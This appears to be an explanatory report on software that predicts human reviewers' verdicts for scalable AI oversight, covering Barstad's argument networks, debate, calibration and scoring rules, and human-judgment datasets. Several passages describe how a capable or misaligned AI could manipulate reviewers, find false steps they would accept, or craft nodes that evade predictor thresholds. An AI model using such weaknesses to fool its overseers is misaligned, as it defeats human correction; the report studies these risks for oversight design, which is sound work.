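# Software that predicts how people judge questions, arguments and code, and whether it could be ready in time to help oversee AI

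## What the predictor is and what it would be used for

A predictor of human judgment is software that takes in a question and some information about a person, and outputs a probability for each answer the person might give. AI developers already use a simpler kind of predictor, the reward model, which is trained on people's ratings of AI output and then supplies ratings in their place while another model trains. Some proposals for keeping very capable AI systems under human oversight require a more advanced predictor, which would estimate whether a particular person, or a particular kind of person, would judge a step in an argument to be valid or a piece of code to match its description. In this report, "the reviewer" means that person, and "the reviewer's verdict" means their answer.

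The case for such software starts from the fact that oversight depends on people checking what AI systems produce, and their capacity to check does not grow with the amount produced. The strain is clearest in software development. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the AI model Claude writes roughly 90% of the code of Claude Code, a programming tool made by the company Anthropic, and nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review in a night. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, reports that AI is speeding up the production of code and that review is the next bottleneck. The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton have studied such bottlenecks across many firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the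 Good News*, counts 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms in the November version of their study. He takes the results to support his own view that programmers now produce code faster than they can read it. A bottleneck in review shows that review has become scarce, but it does not show that reviewers catch fewer errors.

Long arguments would strain reviewers further. Tor Økland Barstad, who has written the fullest proposal for using predicted verdicts in oversight, gives rough estimates in the draft *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*. A reviewer should need about 3 to 30 minutes for one step of a careful proof, and a whole proof could take years, or more than a lifetime. At 30 minutes a step, one full-time reviewer would need about 25 years to review an argument of 100,000 steps, and each step would get only one opinion.

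Barstad's other reason for not relying on people directly is that they may be easy to manipulate. Nobody knows how hard it would be for a system far more capable than its readers to mislead them through text, so he prefers to be cautious. In his draft, he compares showing people AI-written material to touching lava, which should be done as little as possible.

### From a proof to a score

Barstad develops his proposal by repairing a flawed one, in which a superintelligent system writes a mathematical proof and mathematicians review it. That would let the system communicate directly with people, and the proof may be too long for anyone to read. Barstad first replaces the mathematicians with predictions of what they would say. But nobody can test a prediction about a proof that nobody can finish reading, so the AI must also break the proof into steps, each small enough to review in one sitting.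 The predictions can then be tested, at least in principle, by showing a mathematician a step and comparing the answer with the prediction.

The same method could be applied to any argument that is rigorous enough to break into parts. Barstad has in mind arguments for claims such as "this program does what its description says", "this AI design has this safety property" or "this machine would work as described". An operator who asks an AI for a program would also ask for an argument that the program meets the request, and would trust the program only if the argument scored well.

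The argument is written as an argument network, a set of small linked pieces called nodes. Each node holds either an assumption, which a reviewer can accept or reject, or a step of reasoning, which has assumptions, a conclusion, and an explanation of why the conclusion follows. The conclusion of one node can be an assumption in the next, and explicit links record where this happens. The reviewer judges each node without the rest of the network, so the node must explain any terms that need it and avoid ambiguous grammar. In a network arguing that P equals NP, a famous claim about which problems computers can solve efficiently, the reviewer of the last node would say only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions listed there. No reviewer would give an opinion on whether P equals NP.

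The table shows two nodes. The inference node is adapted from one of Barstad's examples, and the code node is an illustration in the same form. The probabilities in both are invented.

| | A node about a logical inference | A node about code |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Socrates counts as human. Everything that counts as human also counts as mortal. | A loop goes through a list of numbers. Each time it reaches a new number `x`, the variable `m` holds the largest of the earlier numbers. The loop then runs `if x > m: m = x`. |
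| Conclusion | Socrates counts as mortal. | After that line has run, `m` holds the largest number so far, with `x` included. |
| Question to the reviewer | Does the conclusion follow from the assumptions? | Does the conclusion follow from the assumptions? |
| Possible prediction | Yes 99%, no 0.5%, unsure 0.5% | Yes 94%, no 2%, unsure 4% |

The code node proves very little by itself. Other nodes would have to establish that `m` starts out as the first number in the list and that the loop reaches every number after it. The nodes support the claim that the program finds the largest number only when taken together. But a network doesn't have to explain a large computation line by line. It can contain a description of a program and an argument that the program is reliable for a certain kind of input, and then use the program's output as a premise.

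Besides answering yes or no about each node, reviewers could report how sure they are and answer questions about the node's quality. The predictor would estimate these responses too. The sample questions in *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* include whether one definition is more ambiguous than another and whether a step breaks a written rule of argument. Barstad sees no reason why answers to these should be much harder to predict than answers about the argument itself. The quality questions matter because a network can be assembled wrongly even when every step looks sound to its reviewer. For example, a link may join two nodes whose statements do not mean quite the same thing.

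A score function then turns the predictions into one number for how far to trust the whole network. Barstad only sketches an algorithm for this. It assigns each node a chance of being wrong, based on the predicted verdicts and on features of the node, and then simulates the network many times. Each run uses those chances to pick at random which nodes are sound, then checks whether the sound nodes are enough to carry the argument from its assumptions to its conclusion. The score is the share of runs that succeed.

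The shape of the network affects how likely its conclusion is to hold. If a conclusion rests on a single chain of 100 steps, and each step independently has a 99% chance of being sound, the whole chain holds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a separate chain of the same length leads to the same conclusion, the chance that at least one of them holds is about 60%. The gain is smaller if the two chains share steps, or contain the same step in different words, because they are then more likely to fail together. A usable score function would have to estimate such dependencies.

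The score function can also give some reviewers more weight than others. If the predictor has enough information about individuals, it can help identify people who are hard to talk into contradictory claims, and their predicted verdicts can count for more. Their predicted objections could also help locate subtle flaws. If, for most nodes, fewer than 0.1% of these careful reviewers would object, but for one node 1% would, that node might contain a subtle flaw even though almost all of them would accept it. Stricter versions would allow only a short list of argument forms and give a score of zero to any network that departs from them. To test whether the rules are strict enough, operators would have AIs argue for a claim and for its opposite, and check whether both arguments can score well (Barstad calls the room to do this "wiggle room").

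### What the proposal takes for granted

Barstad asks the reader to grant several things before the design can start:

- An AI can argue for its claims in a form that splits completely into pieces.
- A reviewer can judge each piece without the others.
- No piece is too much for a smart person to review.
- The AI tries as hard as it can to get a high score on every request, whichever side it has to argue.
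- Programs can predict how various people would respond to questions, arguments and pieces of code.

None of these is safe. Barstad did not explain how to make an AI try equally hard on every request, leaving it as an exercise for the reader. According to the draft, the method also requires that operators have contained the AI successfully and that systems of roughly human ability or above exist, which Barstad thought they did not when he wrote it. He has since called the draft outdated and half-finished.

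The last assumption is the one at issue here. Barstad does not require certainty, and the programs may sometimes make no prediction. They must not be overconfident, which means stating probabilities more extreme than the results justify, but they must also be "confident enough often enough to be useful". A predictor could avoid overconfidence by declining every case, but it would then be worthless. If it instead put 99% on everything, nearly all the information it gave the score function would be misleading.

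Barstad raises the objection that the scheme is circular, because the AI systems that help build the predictors and score functions may be ones that people do not yet trust. If people could trust them with that job, they could ask them the original question and believe the answer. The reply is that some outputs are much easier to grade than others. Nobody can grade a superhuman system's claim that an AI design is safe by looking at the claim, but people can check a prediction that a certain mathematician will reject a certain step by asking the mathematician. Training can therefore reward accurate predictions without anyone having to trust the system's motives.

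Barstad also points out a gap in the reply. Operators may not want to show real people the AI-written nodes, which are the ones the predictions would be used for. Direct tests would then cover only safer material, such as arguments by human authors. As a remedy, Barstad suggests contests between AI predictors, which he calls Bayes-games. Without something like these contests, the predictor's good record would come from a different kind of material than the kind it is used on.

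### Debate and its reward predictor

The idea of using software in place of a human judge is older than argument networks. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through a zero-sum game. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If that holds, honesty is the best strategy, and the judge can get sound answers to questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone.

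A counting example from the paper shows how a judge could settle a large question by checking one small part of it. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some large limit, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob names that half. They repeat this with the half Bob names until one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a range of a billion numbers, this takes about thirty rounds. More generally, if Alice and Bob play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick computations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and trained agents do not play perfectly.

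Training would require a very large number of debates, and human time is expensive. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest training a model on human decisions and letting this reward predictor judge most debates. They expect this to be feasible because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one, so the predictor can be less capable than the debaters and can learn from less data. Researchers can measure its accuracy by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate. Irving and colleagues did not test such a predictor. Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits, with two programs revealing pixels to a third that acted as judge. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six pixels chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater chose the pixels and the dishonest one had to commit to its lie in advance. That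 is encouraging for debate, but the judge had learned from correctly labelled images rather than human verdicts, so the result doesn't show how well software can predict a human judge.

Argument networks also use a predictor of human judgments, but differ from debate in most other ways. A debate follows one path through the tree of possible arguments, and the judge relies on the opponent to steer toward the weakest point. A network sets out the entire argument, including the parts that nobody has challenged. The judge in a debate follows an exchange and picks a winner, while a reviewer of a network sees one node and may not know what the whole argument is about. Debate keeps human judges, and Irving and colleagues think a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough to manipulate someone, especially with an opponent ready to expose the attempt. For them the reward predictor mainly saves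 labour. In Barstad's scheme it also shields people from AI-written text, which makes its errors harder to notice and more harmful. Barstad expects his approach to take more resources than debate. He thinks debate is simpler and may be better suited to systems near human ability, but that networks would give stronger assurance against trickery if anyone could get them to work.

### Predicting an evaluation that may never happen

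In 2018 Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting, described a version that needs no advanced AI, which he called a prediction-augmented evaluation process. In his example, a trusted reviewer named Samantha rates research papers from 1 to 10, but there are far more papers than she can read. Other people predict her rating of each paper as a probability distribution over the scores. At the end of the month, Samantha rates 10 of 100 papers, chosen at random, and her ratings show how good the predictions were. Everyone else uses the predictions for the other 90. If she would normally spend 4 hours on each paper, she can spend 40 hours on each of the 10 in the same total time, so the predictors are predicting a more careful judgment than she could have given all 100. Gooen expected that machine learning could take over some of the predicting once people had made enough predictions for it to learn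 from.

This design depends heavily on the random draw. Any paper might be drawn, so a predictor gains nothing by being less accurate on some of them. Barstad's setting loses this protection wherever operators decide in advance that no person will see a certain kind of node, because a predictor that could recognise such nodes would not be penalised for getting them wrong.

Gooen also said explicitly that the predictors forecast what a given evaluation process will conclude about a paper, and rarely the paper's real quality. The value of the forecast depends on the value of that process.

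### A verdict is not the truth

Every predictor discussed here can forecast reviewers' judgments accurately and still give an invalid step a high score. Suppose a node lists, somewhere among its assumptions, that *x* equals *y*, and then divides both sides of an equation by *x* − *y*. The step is invalid because it divides by zero, but suppose 95% of reviewers would overlook the error and approve. A predictor that puts 95% on approval would be accurate, so more data or a better model would not fix the problem. It is less dangerous when a valid step is too hard for reviewers to follow, because an accurate predictor will then forecast doubt and give a sound argument a low score.

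People also make systematic errors. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. A reward predictor trained on judges with this bias would learn it too. Barstad's plan to hide a network's topic from its reviewers gives them less opportunity to judge this way. But the plan relies more on the score function, which has to pick out the conditions under which people tend to be right. Mathematics and code are the most promising places to look for such conditions, because their terms are less ambiguous than those of most other subjects.

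This leaves four separate questions. The first is whether such software is possible, which depends on whether people's verdicts are regular enough to predict from the material and some facts about the person. The second is whether it can avoid overconfidence, even on AI-written arguments that look unlike anything in its training data. The third is whether it could be ready before the systems it would help to oversee. In an imagined conversation with a friend about the proposal, Barstad says he is not sure but feels somewhat optimistic that it could. The fourth is what follows if an AI comes to model people very well. A misaligned system, one with aims its developers did not intend, could use that skill to find the false steps that reviewers are most likely to accept. Its overseers would need the same skill to find those steps first and rule them out.

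## Deciding what must be predicted and how accurately

Developers cannot yet test whether a predictor is "accurate and not overconfident", because they first have to decide whose verdict it should predict, how long that person has to think, what the question is, and how many errors the score function can tolerate. A predictor could do well under one set of choices and badly under another, so developers have to decide before they collect any data.

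### Whose verdict, and under what conditions

The simplest target is the average reviewer's judgment, measured as the share of some group that would accept a node. Developers can pool answers from many people and need to know little about any of them. But a score function that follows the majority will accept any error that most people overlook, such as the division by zero described earlier.

Predicting how named individuals will respond lets developers design the score function to give more weight to people who are hard to talk into contradictory claims, as long as that isn't just because they always answer "I don't know". Barstad concedes that relying on a very small group would make the predictor harder to test. Among 50 reviewers, a predicted 1% objection rate amounts to half a person, so surveying them about a single node could not confirm it. Developers would have to check the rate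 across many similar nodes.

The same person may also give one verdict after two minutes and another after an hour. *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* lists conditions that might make reviewers think harder, including a minimum time for each question, seeing only one step at a time, reminders of common errors with that kind of step, and high blood sugar. Barstad also wants reviewers to practise on test nodes first, and thinks some nodes could take 30 to 60 minutes. The specification should also cover tools, since a reviewer who can run the code in a node may catch mistakes that are hard to spot by reading it. Stricter conditions should improve the verdicts, but they also take more of reviewers' time, which leaves fewer verdicts for training and testing.

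The software could also predict what people would say if they were more intelligent and rational than any real person. Barstad would start with ordinary people and perhaps move on to these idealised reviewers later. Predicting their judgments might catch things that real reviewers miss, but nobody can test the predictions directly, because there are no idealised reviewers to ask.

For a first predictor, the conclusions real people reach after long thought seem a better target than those of an idealised reviewer. Predicting them keeps some of the benefit and can be tested. Researchers from Oxford, Stanford and the research organisation Ought set up a project to predict such conclusions from signals that are easier to collect. Participants judged estimation problems, political claims and machine-learning papers.

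### Which answers

The score function mainly needs data on whether reviewers agree with a node, but a yes or no doesn't show how confident they are. If reviewers also report their confidence, the score function can accept only the steps that people would endorse with high confidence. In a draft, Barstad suggests testing whether this helps by counting how many steps an AI then needs to reach a contradiction.

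The reviewer's confidence in a judgment is separate from the predictor's confidence that the reviewer will make it. A 95% predicted chance that a reviewer will call a step "probably valid" is much weaker support for the step than a 95% chance of "certainly valid".

When reviewers rate their confidence, one person's "very sure" may be another's "fairly sure". Comparisons avoid this problem because a reviewer can say which of two definitions is more ambiguous without using a scale. Operators could pick some steps they consider excellent and accept only steps that reviewers would judge at least as clear and rigorous. They would also have to decide the exact wording of each question. Barstad points out that "Do you agree that...?" can be leading, and a predictor trained on answers to a leading question may be wrong about answers to a neutral one.

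### Calibration and scoring rules

A predictor is calibrated if the answers to which it assigns a 90% probability occur about 90% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To check this, developers gather the predictions made with roughly 90% probability and count how often people gave the predicted answer.

An overall count can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a predictor gives every node a 95% chance of acceptance, and reviewers accept 99% of the nodes about arithmetic and 91% of an equal number about code. The predictor is calibrated overall but overconfident about code, which matters because an argument that a program is safe would consist largely of nodes about code. In the draft, Barstad asks that predictors be unbiased as well as not overconfident. One way to make that testable is to require calibration separately for each type of node and each group of reviewers.

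Developers also need to score each prediction so they can train and compare predictors. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the usual formulas for a yes/no event. Let *q* be the stated probability, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

- The Brier score is (*y* − *q*)².
- The logarithmic score, or log loss, is −ln *q* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) if it does not.

According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the logarithmic score. Lower is better for both scores.

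Both scores are strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use this term for rules that give forecasters their best expected score only if they report the probabilities they really hold. For the Brier score, suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *q*. The expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *q* = *p*. The expected log loss is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), and setting its slope to zero also gives *q* = *p*.

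The table applies this to an event that happens 90% of the time. The last column uses the absolute error, |*y* − *q*|, which may seem an equally reasonable score.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (honest) | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0.180 |
| 99% (overconfident) | 0.098 | 0.470 | 0.108 |

The overconfident forecast does worse on both proper scores but better on absolute error, where a forecast of 100% would do better still. Training a predictor to minimise absolute error would therefore train it to be overconfident.

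Reviewers often have more than two possible answers, such as yes, no and unsure. The Brier score then adds up the squared errors over all the options and, as *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) explains, runs from 0 to 2. In the earlier example of a node about code, the prediction was 94% yes, 2% no and 4% unsure. It would score about 0.006 if the reviewer said yes and 1.85 if the reviewer said no.

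### Calibrated but useless

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. *Calibeating* (2022) describes two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One gives a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, while the other says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to take an umbrella. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) traces this point to statisticians writing around 1980, who called the quality that the second forecaster lacks "refinement". The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, so it distinguishes the two forecasters.

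The problem would be severe in argument networks, because reviewers would probably accept nearly every node. If they accept 99.9% of nodes, a predictor that gives every node a 99.9% chance of acceptance is calibrated, and its most likely answer is right 99.9% of the time, but it would never single out a bad node. A network's score would then depend on the number and arrangement of its nodes, not on what they contain.

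Simulations of survey respondents show a milder form of the same thing. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), language models estimated the probability of each answer a person might give, and choosing by calibration alone would have favoured the less useful predictions. With only demographic facts about the person, the model was almost perfectly calibrated, with a miscalibration of 0.0001, but its Brier skill score was only 0.03. This score is 0 for always forecasting the overall mix of answers and 1 for perfect prediction. When the model also had an interview and survey answers from the person, its miscalibration was slightly worse, at 0.0014, but its skill score was 0.28.

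Developers should also check more than one score. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that a forecaster who is calibrated under the Brier score is calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule. The theorem does not cover log loss, which has no upper bound. Refinement does not carry over between rules, so which of two predictors looks more informative can depend on the rule used.

### When the predictor declines to answer

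A predictor that may abstain should be measured on both its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its error rate on those cases. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) shows how to trade one against the other for a language model that judges which of two AI answers most people would prefer. The model answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold. The method chooses the threshold so that, with at least a chosen probability, the model's rate of disagreement with the human majority stays within a chosen limit. For example, if the probability is 95% and the limit is 1%, there is at most a 5% chance that the model disagrees with the majority in more than 1% of the cases it answers. A higher threshold generally means fewer errors and fewer answers.

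The guarantee holds on average for cases like those used to set the threshold, but it does not cover a node that an AI has designed to get past the threshold.

Barstad suggests another rule for abstaining, which is to build several predictors on different principles and trust them only where they agree. That would filter out mistakes specific to one design, but not mistakes they all share.

The scoring must not encourage the predictor to guess or to abstain needlessly. *FutureSim* (2026), a test of AI forecasting, gives 0 points for an abstention. In its worked example, a forecast that puts 55% on the wrong Super Bowl winner and 15% on the right one scores below zero, so abstaining would have been better. But a forecaster who knows something useful can still expect to score above zero by answering.

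Even a predictor that rarely abstains will probably abstain somewhere in a long argument. If it answers 99% of nodes and abstains at random, the chance that it answers every node in a chain of 1,000 is about 0.004%. The AI would have to search for an argument in which the predictor can answer every node. Barstad thinks this might be possible, because people can usually argue for a claim in many ways and only a small fraction of those arguments may need to work. If so, abstention mainly limits which claims the method can establish, and a low error rate justifies a large loss of coverage.

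The two kinds of error also have different consequences. If the predictor wrongly predicts an objection, the operators may lose a sound argument. If it misses an objection that a careful reviewer would have made, an unsound step may get through. A specification should therefore set a separate, stricter limit on missed objections.

### How consistent people are

People do not always repeat their own answers, which limits how well anyone can predict them. In *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 2,058 Americans answered about 500 questions, then answered 88 of them again in a final round. Test-retest consistency averaged 81.72% over 17 tasks, on a measure that gives partial credit for similar answers. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants gave exactly the same answer to 79.5% of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, when asked again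 two weeks later. Researchers commonly treat such figures as the highest accuracy to expect from a predictor.

This is a practical ceiling, and a predictor can exceed it. Suppose a reviewer accepts a certain node 90% of the time and rejects it 10% of the time, at random. Two of the reviewer's verdicts match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, but a predictor that always says "accept" is right 90% of the time. Something similar holds for correlations. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe streets look to people, explains that a perfect predictor's correlation with the ratings cannot exceed the square root of their reliability. A reliability of 0.81 would allow a correlation of up to 0.9.

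Memory may distort the figure in the other direction, by making people look more consistent than they are. Park and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.81 between answers given two weeks apart, while surveys held two years apart gave reliability estimates of 0.73 for the same questions. The researchers suggest that some people may have remembered their first answers.

The ceiling is also different if one prediction must serve everybody, because reviewers disagree with each other as well as with themselves. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) estimated this ceiling for a task in which ten people chose one sentence from each pair. It obtained a lower estimate by predicting each person's choice from the majority vote of the other nine, and an upper estimate by including that person's own vote.

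Many studies divide a predictor's accuracy by people's test-retest consistency. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, describe the resulting "normalised accuracy", in which 1.0 means that the predictor matches people's answers as well as they do themselves when asked again. The ratio can make a weak predictor look good, because it includes answers that anyone could have guessed. In the data of Park and colleagues, choosing the most common answer to every question is right 59.3% of the time. Dividing that by the test-retest consistency of 79.5% gives a normalised accuracy of 75%, for a method that uses no information about the individual. The problem is worse on measures that give partial credit. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found that random answers score 0.629 out of 1 on one such measure.

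Economists have a fairer measure, which *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) calls completeness. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) writes it as:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) ÷ (baseline error − best achievable error)

Completeness is calculated here with the most common answer as the baseline and test-retest consistency as a stand-in for the best achievable result. Always predicting the most common answer, which uses no information about the individual, therefore scores 0%. The best simulation that Park and colleagues built without extra training was right 72.8% of the time, which gives it a ratio of 92% but a completeness of 67%.

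### Errors across a whole network

*Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* notes that each application needs its own tolerance for error. In an argument network, the tolerance depends mostly on the length of the argument. The table gives the chance that every prediction is right if errors are independent.

| Reliability per node | 100 nodes | 1,000 nodes | 100,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
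| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

These figures are far above the consistency of survey respondents, and no predictor can be right 99.99% of the time about a person who gives a different answer one time in a hundred. Reaching that accuracy would require nodes so clear that reviewers almost never change their answers. Another option is to predict a panel's verdict. If each of 15 reviewers independently accepts a node with 90% probability, a majority accepts it with a probability of about 99.997%. The panel's verdict is then much easier to predict than any member's, though the majority can still be wrong about the step.

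Slight overconfidence about single nodes also becomes serious at this scale. Suppose the predictor gives each of 1,000 nodes a 99.99% chance of being accepted when the true chance is 99.9%. A score function that uses these predictions will put the chance that reviewers would accept every node at 90%, when it is really 37%. The Brier score would hardly reveal the error, because the expected score per node gets worse by less than 0.1%, while the expected log loss gets worse by about 18%. Log loss is therefore the better test for predictions this close to certainty, although it takes a very large number of test cases to tell 99.9% from 99.99%.

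Errors are unlikely to be independent, since a predictor that misjudges one step will probably misjudge others like it. This can make a single chain more likely to be free of errors, because the errors cluster in a few arguments. With 1,000 nodes and 99.9% reliability per node, the chance that every prediction is right could be anywhere from 0 to 99.9%, depending on how the errors are related. At 99.99% reliability, that chance is at least 90% however the errors are related, because the 1,000 chances of error add up to 10%. A specification that relies on this lower limit doesn't have to assume independence.

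Correlation does more harm where an argument relies on redundancy. If two lines of argument each hold with a probability of 90% and are independent, both fail only 1% of the time. Suppose instead that half of each line's 10% risk comes from a shared flaw, such as a type of step that the predictor always gets wrong. The chance that both fail rises to about 5.3%. Adding more lines with the same flaw could never bring it below 5%, so an operator who wants more assurance has to find a line of argument that fails for different reasons.

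## Collecting human judgments to learn from

Developers need human verdicts both to train a predictor and to test it, and the most useful verdicts take the longest to give. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* mentions judgments that could each take five hours of thought and research. Even at 30 minutes per verdict, 1,000 hours of reviewers' time yields 2,000 verdicts, compared with 120,000 at 30 seconds per verdict.

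Fast verdicts are useful to the extent that they indicate what the reviewer would say after more thought. They probably do this well for steps that are obviously right or wrong. But a reviewer who would find a hidden division by zero in ten minutes may well approve the step in ten seconds, and software trained only on fast verdicts would predict that approval. Training on many fast verdicts and enough slow ones for the software to learn when the fast ones are a good guide might avoid this.

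The form of a question affects the quality of the judgment, so spending more time doesn't guarantee a better one. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two pieces of work and 4.73 minutes to score work against criteria written by experts. The comparisons more accurately reflected the differences in quality that the researchers had built into the work.

### The Oxford and Ought project

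Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried the mixed approach in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks. In the first, Fermi estimation, participants used general knowledge to estimate rough quantities, for example to judge how likely it is that the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. In the second, they judged how likely it was that a claim by an American politician or journalist was true, and they were allowed to search the web.

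Participants gave three probabilities for each question. In the Fermi task, they had 15 seconds for a fast judgment, another 60 seconds to revise it, and 180 more to reach a slow judgment. For political claims, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. In total, participants had a little over four minutes to think about each Fermi question and eight minutes to research each political claim.

The algorithms had to predict particular people's slow judgments. Evans and colleagues trained them on all the slow judgments in the training data, then again with most of those judgments hidden, to imitate a developer who can collect only a few. In the most extreme version, only 3% remained. Several algorithms used collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's answer from the answers of people who responded similarly to other questions. The table gives the mean squared error between the predicted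 probability and the one the person gave, so lower is better.

| Method | Political claims, all slow judgments | Political claims, 3% of them | Fermi, all slow judgments | Fermi, 3% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on everyone's answers to the same question | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Collaborative filtering, matrix factorisation | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Collaborative filtering, nearest neighbours | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
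| Collaborative filtering, neural network | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Collaborative filtering, neural network with steady change over time | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.141 |
| Always guess 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Give the true answer with full confidence (knows the truth) | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Give people's average answer to true or to false statements (knows the truth) | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

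Compared with always guessing 50%, the regression reduced the error by 29% on Fermi questions and by 10% on political claims. With only 3% of the slow judgments, the best method still reduced it by 19% and 7%, so hiding nearly all the slow judgments removed only about a third of the improvement. This is only somewhat encouraging for mixed datasets, because the fast and slow judgments in this one were so alike. The same people and questions could also appear in both the training and the test data, so the figures don't show how well the methods would handle a new question.

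Predicting people's judgments by giving the true answer with full confidence was much worse than guessing 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong. Knowing the truth helped when combined with knowledge of how people usually respond. On political claims, that combination beat every method that lacked the true answers.

### What went wrong, and what language models change

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground. One reason was that slow judgments improved on the accuracy of fast ones by less than they had hoped. Participants could also stop early, so some of the "slow" judgments took 30 seconds or less. The researchers recommend tasks that need more thought and in which each bit of extra work slightly improves the answer, since people avoid work that seems unlikely to help. Better language models don't solve this problem, because a dataset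 in which nobody thought for an hour contains no examples of what an hour of thought would change.

The researchers also couldn't tell real differences between people from noise. Half the participants answered no more than five questions in each task. When the researchers ranked people using a random half of the Fermi data and checked the ranking against the other half, they couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally accurate. They suggest collecting far more data per person, adding practice questions, and asking for answers that carry more information than a single probability.

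More data per person seems to help. Later datasets such as Twin-2K-500 hold hundreds of answers from each participant. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 judgments per person on each task from 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of AI responses. It then gave language models up to eight of a person's earlier judgments and had them predict new ones. Accuracy rose by up to 9.9 percentage points over a model given no information about the person. The largest gains came from adding the annotators' spoken explanations of their choices, which take more effort to collect.

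He and colleagues also recorded how annotators moved through the task on screen, but adding these logs often made the predictions worse. Such signals may still be useful. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses data from a perceptual task in which people chose the better of two items. Their choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but their response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. Response times could help separate close calls from clear ones, if developers find a better way to use them than adding raw logs to a prompt.

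In the *PERSONAJUDGE* study, people who often disagreed with the consensus were harder to predict. They may include careful reviewers, whose unusual objections could reveal subtle flaws.

The remaining problem was that the algorithms could make little use of the questions themselves. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, so few that the language models Evans and colleagues tried tended to overfit. Modern language models largely avoid this problem because they can process a new question and often answer it correctly. The project's data are still public in its *Predicting Slow Judgments* repository, so anyone could repeat the test with a current model.

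But a model that can answer a question may still be bad at predicting how many people would get it wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 language models to estimate the difficulty of exam questions and compared the estimates with students' results. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44 and the more capable GPT-5 only 0.34. Advanced models tended to underestimate the difficulty, and their estimates were closer to each other's than to the students' results. Averaging GPT-5's estimates over several prompts, some with instructions to imagine weaker or stronger students, raised its score to 0.47.

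Newer models have not clearly stopped making this error. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 also tended to underestimate difficulty, and *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites the same error in ten models on a Brazilian exam with 1,031 questions. A predictor with this bias would predict that reviewers will approve valid steps that they actually find too hard to follow. Li and colleagues did not train the models on students' results, so their figures are a baseline that training might improve on.

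### People as forecasters of an evaluator

Part 2 of *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes how another group tested a version of Gooen's proposed evaluation process in 2019, with people making the predictions. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in books, picked ten claims from a history of industrialisation and spent three minutes on a first estimate of each. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude about a claim after about 45 minutes of research, without knowing which claims she would check. She spent six hours researching eight of the ten, chosen at random.

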